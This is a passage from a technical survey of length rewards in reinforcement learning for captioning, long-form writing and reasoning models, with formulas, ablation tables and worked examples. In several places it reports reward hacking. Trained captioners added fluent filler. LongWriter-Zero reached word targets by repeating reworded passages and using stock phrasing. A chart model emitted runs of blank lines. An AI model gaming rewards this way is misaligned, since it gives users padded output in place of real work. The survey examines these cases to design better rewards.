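| Mask, 0.5 to 3 | 313 | 54.0 | 75.9 | −62.7 |
| Mask, 0.5 to 4 | 322 | 55.4 | 75.9 | −54.0 |
| Mask, 0.5 to 5 | 355 | 54.8 | 75.5 | −72.0 |

The lower limit made the biggest difference. A mask with an upper limit of 3 and no lower limit gave almost the same results as no length control, because captions averaged about 80 in length and were rarely too long. Adding a lower limit of 0.5 raised the average to 313.

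Among the masks with a lower limit of 0.5, correctness and question-answering scores generally rose with average caption length up to about 280, then levelled off. The preference score hardly changed between average lengths of 121 and 203 but was much worse for the longest captions, although it improved slightly from 313 to 322. An average length of about 200 was therefore a reasonable compromise for this model and these references.

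The upper limit poorly predicts the length that training will produce. With a limit of 6 instead of 5, the average length fell from 355 to 280 and the preference score rose by 35 points. There is no obvious reason for a looser limit to have these effects, so the difference may reflect variation between training runs.

A high DCScore doesn't always require longer captions. Training with the linear penalty produced captions with an average length of 90 that scored 52.7, slightly above the 52.0 of captions more than twice as long. Training without length control produced captions that were only a little shorter but scored 39.0. The small difference in length is unlikely to explain the 13.7-point gap, so the penalty may also have changed the content of the captions.

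Small differences on CapArena deserve little weight. Ye and colleagues report results for the full method in two sets of ablations. DCScore (52.0) and average length (203) are the same in both, but CaptionQA is 75.0 in one and 75.3 in the other, and CapArena is −12.0 and −19.0. They don't explain the discrepancy. Two separate training runs would be unlikely to match exactly on both length and DCScore, so the researchers may have evaluated the same model twice and received different answers from the judge models. If so, repeating the evaluation can change the CapArena score by seven points. The drop from −19.0 to −62.7 between upper limits of 2 and 3 is far larger.

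For the main results, Ye and colleagues gave precision a weight of 0.1 and the other two rewards 0.3 each. All three models they trained improved on all three benchmarks.

| Base model | Average length | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74 → 124 | 23.0 → 36.6 | 46.4 → 55.4 | −94.0 → −65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 131 → 175 | 43.3 → 50.8 | 70.0 → 75.0 | −34.0 → −3.8 |
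| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 136 → 192 | 46.0 → 53.4 | 74.9 → 79.1 | 13.7 → 28.5 |

The captions became 34% to 68% longer. By comparison, CapRL roughly tripled the length of the 3B model's captions and lowered the model's preference score.

A length range can't prevent padding that fits inside it. When Ye and colleagues kept the length mask but removed the requirement that assertions refer to something a person could point to, the average length rose only from 203 to 240, but all three scores fell below those of the untrained model, with CapArena dropping to −85.7. The model had learned to add fluent commentary that judges could accept as true. One caption of three stone blocks described the scene as "serene and contemplative" and ended with a reflection on the beauty of nature. Preventing this kind of padding therefore depended on the definition of precision.

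### Normalising the rewards separately

BalCapRL normalises each reward separately, takes their weighted sum, and normalises that sum again across the whole training batch. Without the separate normalisation, the model's DCScore fell from 52.0 to 38.0, CaptionQA from 75.0 to 67.0 and CapArena from −12.0 to −71.8, all worse than the untrained model's scores. The average length fell to 96, even with the length mask still in use.

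Ye and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of information that Liu and colleagues described for yes-or-no rewards, and they prove that it also occurs with graded scores. A hypothetical group of three captions shows a related problem.

| Precision | Coverage | Total | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.71 | −0.06 |
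| 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 0.03 |
| 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.00 | −0.71 | 0.03 |

The totals are almost equal, but dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns a difference of 0.05 into a strong preference for the least precise caption. Normalising each reward separately leaves all three advantages close to zero. Captions of different lengths often involve this trade-off, so adding the rewards before normalising could make training respond strongly to small, accidental differences. Nobody has tested whether this caused the decline in BalCapRL.

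### Precision rewards and brief captions

In video captioning, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaVid-R1*, controlled brevity through the weight of the precision reward instead of a length term. The main part of their caption reward is

coverage + α · precision

Both scores compare the events in the caption with those in a reference. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.5 to discourage the model from raising precision by writing shorter captions. They also trained a model with α = 1. The table shows models trained only on captions. VidCapBench tests whether a judge model can answer questions about a video from its caption.

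| Reward | DREAM-1K F1 | DREAM-1K coverage | DREAM-1K precision | VidCapBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 37.0 | 29.9 | 48.6 | 10.3 |
| α = 0.5 | 32.9 | 30.6 | 35.6 | 12.2 |
| α = 0.5, with keyword reward | 34.8 | 30.6 | 40.4 | 13.0 |

When the reward put full weight on precision, the captions became extremely concise. This model had the highest F1 score on DREAM-1K, which uses the same scoring method as the training reward, but the lowest accuracy on VidCapBench. A researcher who checked only DREAM-1K would have chosen the model whose captions were least useful for answering questions.

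Chen and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. But coverage on DREAM-1K fell by only 0.7 points, so the concise captions still mentioned nearly as many of the reference events. They probably left out details that the VidCapBench questions cover but the DREAM-1K references do not. How serious that loss is depends on what the captions are for.

The keyword reward raised precision without reducing coverage, so the model evidently didn't have to omit events to become more precise. The reward gives credit for up to two words that mark the order of events, such as "then", and deducts points for speculative words such as "possibly". *VidBridge-R1* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the model's final name, reports that simply combining rewards for captioning and question answering made the model worse at both. A precision weight chosen for captioning alone might therefore need adjusting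 when a model also trains on other tasks.

BalCapRL had no such problem with precision once its length mask was in place. As the precision weight rose from 0 to 0.1 and then 0.3, the average length increased from 163 to 175 and then 203. This may be because the mask's lower limit ruled out very short captions, while a higher precision weight reduced the relative influence of the language judge, which penalizes overloaded sentences. At weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, DCScore stayed between 52.0 and 52.8 and CaptionQA between 74.9 and 75.3. A lower limit on length may therefore make results less sensitive to the precision weight.

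### An expected length without a reference

In *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*, Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a sound-captioning model without reference captions, so they chose one expected length for all captions. Their reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of captions, scored each caption from 0 to 1. In early experiments, the captioner often raised this score by writing longer captions.

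The researchers then changed the reward to

r′ = r − α · (1 − Lₑ/L) · max(0, L − Lₑ)

where L is the caption's length and Lₑ is the expected length, which they set to 13. The penalty is zero up to that length and then rises steeply. With α = 0.4, a caption of length 16 loses 0.23 and one of length 20 loses 0.98, nearly the whole range of the original reward. For their proprietary data, Hegde and colleagues raised α to 1, and at that setting a caption of length 18 loses 1.39. In practice the penalty acts as a ceiling a few words above the expected length.

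Human listeners preferred the trained captioner to the original in 48.0% of decided comparisons on ordinary AudioCaps clips and in 53.9% on difficult ones. On the proprietary data, the shares were 53.4% and 59.1%. After their early experiments, Hegde and colleagues did not test the model without the penalty, so it is impossible to tell from the win rates how much the penalty contributed.

The formula would need rescaling for long descriptions because the penalty depends on the number of extra words as well as the proportion. With an expected length of 600 and α = 0.4, a caption of 630 words would lose 0.57 for being 5% too long. Dividing the excess by the expected length would make the penalty for a 5% overrun the same for short and long captions.

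### Dependence on the reference

A length term based on a reference also depends on how wordy the reference's writer is. Suppose one captioner describes a video in 200 words and another uses 600. In UGC-VideoCaptioner, a new caption of 280 words would earn the full length reward if the shorter caption were the reference, and none if the longer one were. Switching from the shorter reference to the longer one would also make the new caption lose the language reward in BalCapRL. Neither method checks whether the longer reference contains more useful information or just more words.

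The quality of the reference caption also matters. Ye and colleagues repeated their training with the dataset's original captions, which an older model, GPT-4V, had written. The table compares this run with the full method and with a version without the coverage reward.

| Training | Average length | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References from GPT-5-mini | 203 | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |
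| References from GPT-4V | 152 | 46.8 | 73.6 | −17.3 |
| References from GPT-5-mini, no coverage reward | 152 | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 |

With the older references, DCScore and CaptionQA scores were lower than with no coverage reward, while the difference on CapArena is too small to be meaningful. Rewarding coverage with poor references can therefore be worse than not rewarding it. But the references in BalCapRL also set the length range, and the judge may use them to check whether an assertion is true. Replacing them changed all of this at once, so the shorter captions could be due to shorter references or to weaker guidance about content. An experiment that used one set of references for length and another for coverage could separate these effects.

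The choice of judge mattered less for the 3B model. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-5.4 left DCScore at 50.8 and raised CaptionQA from 75.0 to 75.9. For the 7B model, the stronger judge raised CapArena from 28.5 to 41.7 while average length fell from 192 to 172. A better judge can improve captions without making them longer, even with the same references.

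## A length target for each writing request: LongWriter-Zero and ACE-RL

A writing request rarely comes with a reference text, but it often states or implies a length. "Write a 3,000-word essay" states one, and a request for a business plan implies a longer text than a request for a social media post. Two experiments in 2025 used a language model to turn each request into a length target for the reward. The model being trained isn't given the target, so it has to infer a suitable length from the request.

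### Predicting a range of words

In LongWriter-Zero, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to write texts of thousands of words. They collected real requests from two public sets of chatbot conversations and kept those that called for long, high-quality writing. A separate reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then predicted a range of words for each one. Its instructions cover several cases:

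- If the request gives a number, the range is 10% either side of it, so a 3,000-word essay gets 2,700 to 3,300 words.
- "No more than 2,000 words" becomes 1,800 to 2,000, and "at least 2,000 words" becomes 2,000 to 2,200.
- If there is no number, the type of text decides. A high school essay gets 800 to 1,000 words and an academic paper on green cities gets 6,000 to 10,000.
- A question about how to start writing a thesis gets 400 to 800 words, because the user wants advice and not the thesis.

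The second rule stops a model from meeting "no more than 2,000 words" with a single paragraph. It is also stricter than the user's request, since a 1,500-word reply obeys the limit but falls outside the range.

### The three-part length reward

If L is the output's length and the predicted range runs from L_lower to L_upper, the length reward is

L / L_lower, if L < L_lower

1, if L_lower ≤ L ≤ L_upper

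(L_max − L) / (L_max − L_upper), if L > L_upper

L_max is the length at which the reward for an overlong text reaches zero. Wu and colleagues give no value for it, so the table shows two possibilities for a 3,000-word essay. One is 6,600 words, twice the upper limit, and the other is 10,500 words, roughly the 14,000 tokens at which outputs were cut off during training. The advantages are calculated with the three outputs as a group.

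| Words | Reward, L_max = 6,600 | Advantage | Reward, L_max = 10,500 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,350 | 0.50 | −0.71 | 0.50 | −1.26 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 4,950 | 0.50 | −0.71 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

Anyone reproducing the method has to choose the maximum, and the choice affects how strongly training discourages long essays. With the lower maximum, training discourages the short essay and the long one equally, while with the higher maximum it barely discourages an essay 50% over the limit.

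### Repetition as a way to reach the target

The formula counts only words, so two other rewards have to stop the model from reaching 3,000 words with near-identical paragraphs. One is a writing reward, which comes from a model that Wu and colleagues built on Qwen2.5-72B and trained on people's preferences between texts. The other is a format reward, which checks that the output has one thinking section followed by one answer, and lowers the score for passages that overlap in meaning.

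The training program normalises each reward within the group and averages the three advantages:

A = (A_length + A_writing + A_format) / 3

Here is a hypothetical group of four essays written for the 3,000-word request, with L_max at 6,600.

| Essay | Length reward | Writing reward | Format reward | Averaged advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,350 words, well written | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 3,000 words, well written | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.67 |
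| 3,000 words, half of it repeated | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 4,950 words, rambling | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.29 |

If the format reward didn't check for repetition, all four format scores would be 1 and their advantages would be 0, which would raise the padded essay's average from −0.69 to −0.11. If the writing reward didn't penalize the repetition either, the padded essay would score the same as the good essay of the same length.

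Wu and colleagues report that during training the model sometimes met the length requirement by inserting slightly altered copies of earlier passages, despite penalties for overlapping sentences and repeated word sequences. They added a multi-stage repetition check, which they say substantially reduced the most common tricks but didn't eliminate them. They give no rates, so it is hard to judge how much padding remains in the finished model. The model also exploited the writing reward by using stock openings such as "Early morning..." and sophisticated terms that the text didn't need.

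Crude padding is easier to catch than subtle padding. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to reason about charts, a reward for longer reasoning sometimes produced runs of blank lines. A rule that gives zero for more than five line breaks in a row catches these. Catching a paragraph that paraphrases an earlier one requires a judge that can compare meaning across thousands of words. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested more than 20 reward models and found that they still judge long texts poorly, with results that vary with the text's length and the position of the error.

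### What LongWriter-Zero achieved

Before reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues gave the final model extra pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, reports and papers. During reinforcement learning, the model planned each text in a thinking section before writing it. The two main benchmarks were Arena-Write and WritingBench. Arena-Write has 100 writing requests, and a judge model compares each answer with those of six other models to produce an Elo rating. WritingBench scores answers from 1 to 10 and has a separate score for length requirements.

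| Version | Arena-Write | WritingBench, overall | WritingBench, length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LongWriter-Zero | 1,447 | 8.69 | 8.5 |
| Without extra pretraining | 1,221 | 8.12 | 7.4 |
| Without extra pretraining or thinking | 668 | 8.04 | 7.0 |

The full model had the highest overall score of the models compared on both benchmarks, narrowly ahead of Qwen3-235B, which scored 1,343 and 8.68. Its length score of 8.5 was slightly below DeepSeek-R1's 8.7 and Qwen3-235B's 8.8.

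All three versions trained with the length reward, so these ablations do not isolate its effect, but they do show that it was not enough by itself. The version without extra pretraining or thinking scored 7.0 for length, below the 7.5 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller general-purpose chat model. It also did worse than the same 32-billion-parameter model after Wu and colleagues trained it with supervised fine-tuning on existing examples of long writing. The fine-tuned model scored 964 on Arena-Write and 8.08 on WritingBench, and reinforcement learning beat those scores only once the model could plan.

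Planning seems to help with length in particular. The version that planned earned higher length rewards during training than the one that didn't, and Wu and colleagues think this is because planning gave it better control of length. The thinking section grew at first and then levelled off, which they say is because drafting whole paragraphs in advance helps little.

The Arena-Write ratings need some caution because the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, is also the model on which Wu and colleagues built the writing reward, so the two may share preferences. The judge is also told to consider whether the length meets the user's expectations, so a length reward could raise the ratings without improving the prose. A separate evaluation on about 200 requests used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and people compared LongWriter-Zero with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Both GPT-4.1 and the human judges preferred LongWriter-Zero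 overall, so the gains were not due only to Qwen2.5-72B's preferences.

### A gentler target in ACE-RL

In *ACE-RL*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) combined a length target with a checklist. They collected 32,000 requests for long texts, and Qwen3-235B wrote a checklist for each, with 5.48 items on average. The items cover what the user asked for and what a good answer would include even if the user didn't ask for it. The model then used each request and its checklist to predict a suitable length. These targets averaged 2,269, counted in words for English and in characters for Chinese.

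With a target length T, the relative error is δ = |L − T| / T, and the length reward is

1, if δ ≤ 0.2

exp(−0.5 · (δ − 0.2)), if δ > 0.2

The 0.2 is the tolerance and the 0.5 is the decay factor, which sets how fast the reward falls. For a target of 3,000 words, any length from 2,400 to 3,600 earns the full reward. The 1,350-word essay earns 0.84 and the 4,950-word essay 0.80. An empty answer would still earn 0.67. The how-to experiment described earlier used the same tolerance and a much steeper curve of the same kind. An output 1.53 times as long as its target earned 0.13 there and would earn 0.85 here.

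The total reward is the average of the length reward and the checklist reward, in which each item counts as met, partly met or not met. On a checklist of average size, meeting one more item raises the total by about 0.09, while writing 1,350 words when 3,000 were requested lowers it by 0.08. A model can therefore make up for missing more than half the requested length by meeting one more item, though a longer text will usually meet more of them.

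Chen and colleagues don't test the method without the length reward. In their main comparison, they replace the checklist with a judge model's general rating of quality. The table gives WritingBench scores out of 100 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Training | Overall | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.04 | 55.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on long texts | 62.11 | 59.86 |
| Reinforcement learning with a general judge | 70.28 | 69.77 |
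| ACE-RL | 78.57 | 77.91 |

ACE-RL beat the general judge by 8.3 points overall and by 8.1 points for length. Since the length score didn't improve more than the rest, the length reward may not have caused much of the gain.

One published answer shows how loose the control is. When asked for a company introduction of approximately 600 words, the trained model wrote about 480. That is at the lower edge of the tolerance, yet the answer carries the label "(Approx. 600 words)".

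### Pairwise comparison without a length term

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, trained writing models with no length term in the reward. A judge model compares each new text with a reference answer to the same request, and the reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Each request has several references of increasing quality, some from strong commercial models. When the model in training beats one reference, it is compared with the next.

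Length affects this reward only through the judge's decision. Lei and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore length, to treat severe repetition as a loss, and to prefer the answer that better follows the user's instructions. If a user asks for 3,000 words and gets 1,000, the first and third instructions conflict, and the outcome depends on how the judge weighs them. The only firm limit on length is a cut-off at 10,000 tokens.

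Qwen2.5-7B, after supervised training on writing, averaged 82.17 over three benchmarks, and Writing-RL raised this to 84.49. So long texts can improve without a length term, at least when the model has already learned to write them from examples. On WritingBench, comparing texts in pairs led to a score of 86.98, against 84.50 for scoring them one at a time.

The results don't measure how well the model keeps to a requested length. One of the three benchmarks, LongBench-Write, has a quality score and a length score, but Lei and colleagues use only the quality score, whose instructions exclude length requirements. They also don't report how long the essays were before and after training. A judge-based reward could have made them longer. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) added length penalties to its training on open-ended tasks to prevent excessively long answers.

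Lei and colleagues also tested LongWriter-Zero, which averaged 76.65 on their benchmarks. Their own model, trained without a length term, scored well above that, but this doesn't clearly show that their method is better, because the two models had different starting points and Lei and colleagues were comparing a rival with their own work. Scores also vary between laboratories. On WritingBench, LongWriter-Zero gets the equivalent of 86.9 from its developers, 82.9 from Lei and colleagues and 80.3 from Chen and colleagues.

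### Length as the only reward, with explicit targets

The missing ablation has a partial substitute in Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*. They trained four chat models on 8,732 requests that each state a length between 10 and 4,000 words. One of their baselines uses GRPO with length as the only reward:

R = max(0, 1 − |L − T| / T)

Singhal and colleagues used almost the same formula in 2023, but here T comes from the request. The table shows three scores before and after this training. The first measures how closely outputs match a requested length, the second rates the quality of long texts, and the third, from the benchmark IFEval, measures how well the model follows instructions in general.

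| Model | Length score | Writing quality | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 → 54.1 | 68.5 → 69.5 | 73.0 → 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 → 70.9 | 78.6 → 75.7 | 80.6 → 79.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 → 64.0 | 48.9 → 48.2 | 81.2 → 78.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 → 67.4 | 62.9 → 58.9 | 85.9 → 73.4 |

Rewarding models for matching a stated length teaches them to do so, but the effects on their other skills range from negligible to serious. At the serious end, Llama-3.1-8B became considerably worse at following instructions, and its score on school mathematics fell from 82.5 to 74.2.

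Zhang and colleagues then added a second exercise, which trains the model to give the word counts of its own earlier outputs. The length scores rose further, to between 66.4 and 80.6, and writing quality ended above its original level for three of the models and half a point below it for Llama-3.1-8B. This result and the benefit of planning in LongWriter-Zero suggest that models miss length targets partly because they misjudge how long a text is, a skill that a reward for the right length teaches only indirectly.

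They handle repetition differently. They discard outputs with repeating loops before computing the advantages, so the model is neither rewarded nor penalized for them. This filter would probably miss the reworded paragraphs that Wu and colleagues observed.

### Wrong targets and requests that imply no length

All the requests in that experiment state their length. LongWriter-Zero and ACE-RL also handle requests that don't, such as "explain the causes of the First World War", for which 400 words and 4,000 words could both be right. The predictor must still give a range, at most 3,000 words wide in LongWriter-Zero's instructions and 2,000 in ACE-RL's. In effect, the trained model learns to write at the lengths the predictor tends to predict. Neither paper checks these predictions against what people wanted.

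A wrong range has a strong effect in LongWriter-Zero because the length reward is normalised separately. Suppose that four answers have 800, 900, 1,000 and 1,100 words, and that 900 words would be ideal. If the predicted range is 2,700 to 3,300, the length advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If it is 300 to 600, the order is reversed. Whenever all the answers fall on the same side of the range, the length part pushes towards it at full strength, regardless of the size of the predictor's error, and only the writing and format parts can counteract it. An overestimate is probably more harmful, since an answer that is already complete can reach the range only through padding.

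ACE-RL is less sensitive to a mistaken target. If the target is wrongly set at 3,000 words, length accounts for a difference of only 0.02 between the total rewards of the 800-word and 1,100-word answers, about a fifth of the value of one checklist item. Length would decide the ranking only when the checklist scores were nearly tied. But the length reward is just as weak when the user really did ask for 3,000 words. A designer could use a strict formula for stated lengths and a lenient one for predicted lengths, but each paper applies a single formula to all requests. Also, if ACE-RL's checklist leaves out an important topic, the predicted length may be too short as well, and then neither reward encourages the model to cover that topic.

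LongWriter-Zero's predictor returns a length range of 0 to 0 for requests that nobody could fulfil, such as "Read and analyze this paper" with no paper attached. The reward formula then favours the shortest reply, which is reasonable when all the model can do is ask for the paper. But the predictor's instructions prescribe the same range when a suitable length would exceed 12,000 words. Unless the developers removed those requests before training, a request for a novella would train the model to write as little as possible.

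Later work on writing has changed the kind of target, but no published comparison seems to train the same model on accurate and inaccurate ranges. One alternative, which needs no prediction, is to compare each answer with the average length of its group. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) includes a variant that does this and applies length pressure in both directions to all answers. The variant shortened answers by 58.3%, while the full method, which applies pressure in one direction and only to better-than-average answers, shortened them by 32.4%. The variant also produced lower-quality answers when the researchers matched the amount of compression.

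*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler prediction, sorting creative requests into long forms, such as novels, and short forms, such as poems and slogans. Long texts have only a minimum length and short ones only a maximum, because the researchers saw long texts stop too early and short ones ramble. Within those limits, a judge that compares answers in pairs determines which lengths are rewarded. A win is worth 2 and a loss −2, while the length penalty can reach 5, so a winning text far outside its limit scores below a losing text of acceptable length. A short fable misclassified as a long narrative could therefore lose up to 5 points for being short, however good it was.

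## Length rewards that change during training: ToolRL, VL-Cogito and evolving penalties

Researchers call a length reward "dynamic" in two senses. In one, the target differs between examples, as in LongWriter-Zero, where each writing request has its own word-count range that stays fixed throughout training. In the other, the length term changes as training proceeds, so the same output can earn different scores early and late in a run. Video-R1 uses the same length window for every example throughout training, so it isn't dynamic in either sense.

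In *ToolRL*, a "dynamic" length reward has a target that rises with the training step and is the same for every example. *VL-Cogito* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses "dynamic" for targets that differ between questions, although it also switches the length reward on partway through training. In *When Rewards Disagree*, a controller adjusts the weight of the length reward over time, and in *Not All Tokens Matter* the reward changes sign.

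### A target that rises with the training step

*ToolRL* trains small language models to call external tools. The model writes out its thoughts before each call, and the length reward applies only to those thoughts. The researchers first used min(L / 512, 1), where L is the number of tokens in the thoughts. They chose 512 because the untrained model rarely wrote even half that much. This reward converged quickly without improving performance much, so they made the target grow:

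min(L / (L_target · (1 + p)), 1)

Here L_target is 512 and p is the share of training completed, so the target doubles from 512 to 1,024 tokens. A 768-token thought would earn the full reward under the fixed target, but only 0.75 at the end of training under the rising one. For thoughts under 512 tokens, the rising target reduces the reward for each extra token, so a 300-token thought earns 0.59 at the start and 0.29 at the end. The rising target therefore strengthens the incentive to lengthen only for thoughts that are already longer than 512 tokens.

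Reasoning grew longer more steadily when the target length rose during training, especially for the Llama model, but the scores did not improve. The table shows overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, which tests whether a model chooses the right tools and fills in their settings correctly.

| Model | Untrained | No length reward | Fixed target | Rising target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
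| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4% | 46.2% | 33.2% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0% | 53.0% | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 44.1% | 45.0% | 43.2% |

The rising target did worse than the fixed one for all three models. The researchers call the fixed reward's effect minimal, but it lowered the smallest model's score by 13 points. Much of that model's decline was on questions for which no available tool was suitable. It handled 56.4% of these correctly without a length reward, 4.5% with the fixed target and 25.1% with the rising one.

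The researchers attribute the losses to overthinking. The way GRPO compares rollouts may also have contributed. The length reward could add at most 1 to the total reward, while correctness contributed between −3 and 3. But training sampled only four rollouts per prompt, and whenever all four made the same tool call in the right format, length alone determined which ones training reinforced.

### A target taken from the model's correct answers

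Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about images, ranging from geometry problems to charts. The model writes 16 responses to each question, and the target T is the average length of the correct ones. If none is correct, T is a preset maximum. With the settings in the paper, the length reward is

−½ · (1 + cos(π · L / T))

A response at the target length earns 0. One that is half or one and a half times as long earns −0.5, and one twice as long earns −1. Under the formula as written, the reward then rises again, returning to 0 at three times the target length, so anyone reusing it should limit the cosine's input range.

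Such a target cannot raise lengths much by itself. If the correct and wrong responses to a question are equally long, the target is the group's current average. Most of the incentive to write longer responses probably comes from questions without a single correct response, where the target is the preset maximum. Responses to these questions tie on accuracy, so they are ranked by length unless they also differ in format. To limit the growth in length, Yuan and colleagues multiply the advantages for these questions by 0.25.

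VL-Cogito also delays the length reward until the last of three training stages, which emphasize easy questions for 100 steps, medium ones for 100 and hard ones for about 200. Adding the reward to ordinary GRPO from the start gave inconsistent results across benchmarks. The paper attributes this to badly formatted responses, which count as wrong early in training, so the method misclassifies many questions as difficult and pushes their responses to become longer.

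| Training | Average accuracy on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.1% |
| GRPO with the length reward | 58.6% |
| GRPO in three stages | 58.9% |
| GRPO in three stages, with the length reward in the last | 59.5% |

In the last stage, with a preset maximum of 500, the average response grew from about 280 tokens to 500. Under ordinary GRPO it stayed between 250 and 300. Adding the length reward to the staged training raised accuracy by 0.6 points. Scores rose by 1.3 or 1.4 points on three of the mathematics and logic tests and fell by 0.5 on chart questions.

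Yuan and colleagues also tried maximums of 500, 750 and 1,000 tokens and compared them with a fixed reward that pushed every wrong response towards 750. They report noticeably higher accuracy and generally shorter responses with the dynamic targets, but they show these results in a chart and don't give the values in the text. As the maximum rose from 500 to 1,000, responses to mathematics questions grew steadily longer, while those on two easier benchmarks stayed short. This comparison is good evidence for adapting the target to the question, but it doesn't test whether the target should change during training, because each run kept the same maximum throughout.

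### A weight that follows the average length

Instead of moving the target, a designer can keep it constant and adjust how much length counts. *When Rewards Disagree* tests such a controller, taken from earlier work on text reasoning, as a baseline for its own method. The model describes the events in a video, reasons about them and then answers a question. Its total reward is

format score + 2 · task score + λ · length score

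The length score is the one described earlier, which falls between 1,596 and 4,096 tokens. The weight λ starts at 1. After each step, the training program calculates the average response length M over the whole batch and changes the weight to

λ + 0.01 · (M − 2,500) / 2,500

keeping it between 0 and 5. If responses average 3,000 tokens, λ rises by 0.002 per step, and if they average 2,000, it falls by the same amount. The controller uses the average length because the average length score would provide no information once every response was below 1,596 tokens.

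The table compares the controller with fixed weights of 1, 2 and 1, and with the paper's own method, which recalculates the weights for each group of rollouts from the correlations between their rewards. The first two benchmarks measure the share of queries for which the predicted time interval overlaps enough with the true one, and VideoMME measures accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Weights | Charades-TimeLens | ActivityNet-Captions | VideoMME |
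|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 42.9 at 931 tokens | 44.0 at 2,013 | 68.0 at 4,310 |
| Batch-level controller | 40.2 at 556 | 42.2 at 1,212 | 65.7 at 3,806 |
| Recalculated for each group | 43.4 at 579 | 44.2 at 1,231 | 67.7 at 3,736 |

The controller cut response length by about 40% on the first two benchmarks and 12% on the third, but accuracy fell by roughly two to three points. A stronger fixed weight would also have shortened the responses. With the length weight set to 4, the score on Charades-TimeLens was 37.8 at 468 tokens. Linear interpolation between this result and the one for the original fixed weights gives a score of about 38.8 at 556 tokens, the controller's response length, so the controller probably did slightly better than a fixed weight would have at that length.

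Recalculating the weights for each group preserved accuracy much better. The researchers argue that the right trade-off differs between prompts, because responses are safe to shorten only when they already agree. As in the work of Yuan and colleagues, adapting to each example seems to have mattered more than adapting over time. However, the researchers tuned the controller's target to match the response length of their own method, and a target chosen for accuracy might have produced a better trade-off.

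### Rewarding length first and penalising it later

*Not All Tokens Matter* rewards long reasoning early in training because the model is still discovering how to solve problems. The experiments use PPO on mathematics problems. A small separate model first divides the tokens of each solution into significant ones, such as numbers and steps of a derivation, and insignificant ones, such as filler. The reward discourages insignificant tokens throughout. For significant tokens in wrong solutions, the length term is

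k · L / L_ref, if k ≥ β

−α · t · L / L_ref, if k < β

L is the number of significant tokens and L_ref the number in a reference solution. The slope k measures how fast accuracy has risen over recent steps. When k falls below the threshold β, the researchers treat progress as stalled. From then on, length reduces the reward by an amount that grows with t, the number of steps since the switch. The early bonus can only offset a fixed deduction for wrong solutions, so a model can't earn a positive reward by making a wrong solution longer.

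The results below are for a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Length reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% at 2,771 tokens | 85.4% at 1,310 | 32.3% at 4,146 |
| Sign-changing part only | 79.0% at 2,204 | 84.3% at 955 | 33.9% at 2,632 |
| Significance-based part only | 81.4% at 1,734 | 86.7% at 742 | 36.0% at 2,841 |
| Both | 82.2% at 894 | 87.0% at 563 | 36.8% at 1,648 |

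The change of sign alone shortened solutions but lowered accuracy on two of the three benchmarks. Combined with the significance-based part, it roughly halved solution length on MATH500 and slightly raised accuracy. The combined result comes from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. The choice of checkpoint matters because the penalty keeps growing throughout training.

The paper also gives a theoretical argument for the schedule. Suppose accuracy rises with length up to some point and then levels off. Under a constant penalty, the model stops before that point, at the length where the penalty for one more token outweighs the accuracy it adds. With the schedule, the model reaches the plateau first and then shortens its solutions. But if the final penalty equals the constant one, the same condition determines the final length, so the model ends at the same length and accuracy.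 The schedule can therefore help only if the model learns something while its solutions are long and retains it after they shorten, such as a better way of solving problems. The argument assumes a fixed relation between length and accuracy, so it doesn't cover this possibility.

### From reasoning to descriptions

All of these comparisons between fixed and changing length rewards involve reasoning traces or responses that are mostly reasoning. The responses in *When Rewards Disagree* are the closest to captions because they include a description of the video's events, but the task score depends only on the final answer.

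Rewarding length first and penalising it later is the idea least likely to transfer to captioning. A model can learn a method from long solutions and later apply it in fewer steps, but a captioner that might learn to notice more details during a long phase still needs words to report each one. A penalty that kept growing would eventually remove details along with padding. A safer version for captions, which nobody appears to have tested, would introduce the penalty when coverage stops rising and hold it steady as soon as coverage falls.

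A target based on the model's own correct answers would also behave differently for captions, which are rarely simply right or wrong. The designer would need a threshold, such as conveying 60% of the reference facts. If four captions have 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens and only the two longest pass, the target is their average of 450 tokens, while the whole group averages 350. As the captions grow, the target can keep rising until nearly all of them pass. A precision threshold would tend to lower the target, because shorter captions pass it more easily. The choice of threshold would therefore largely determine caption length.

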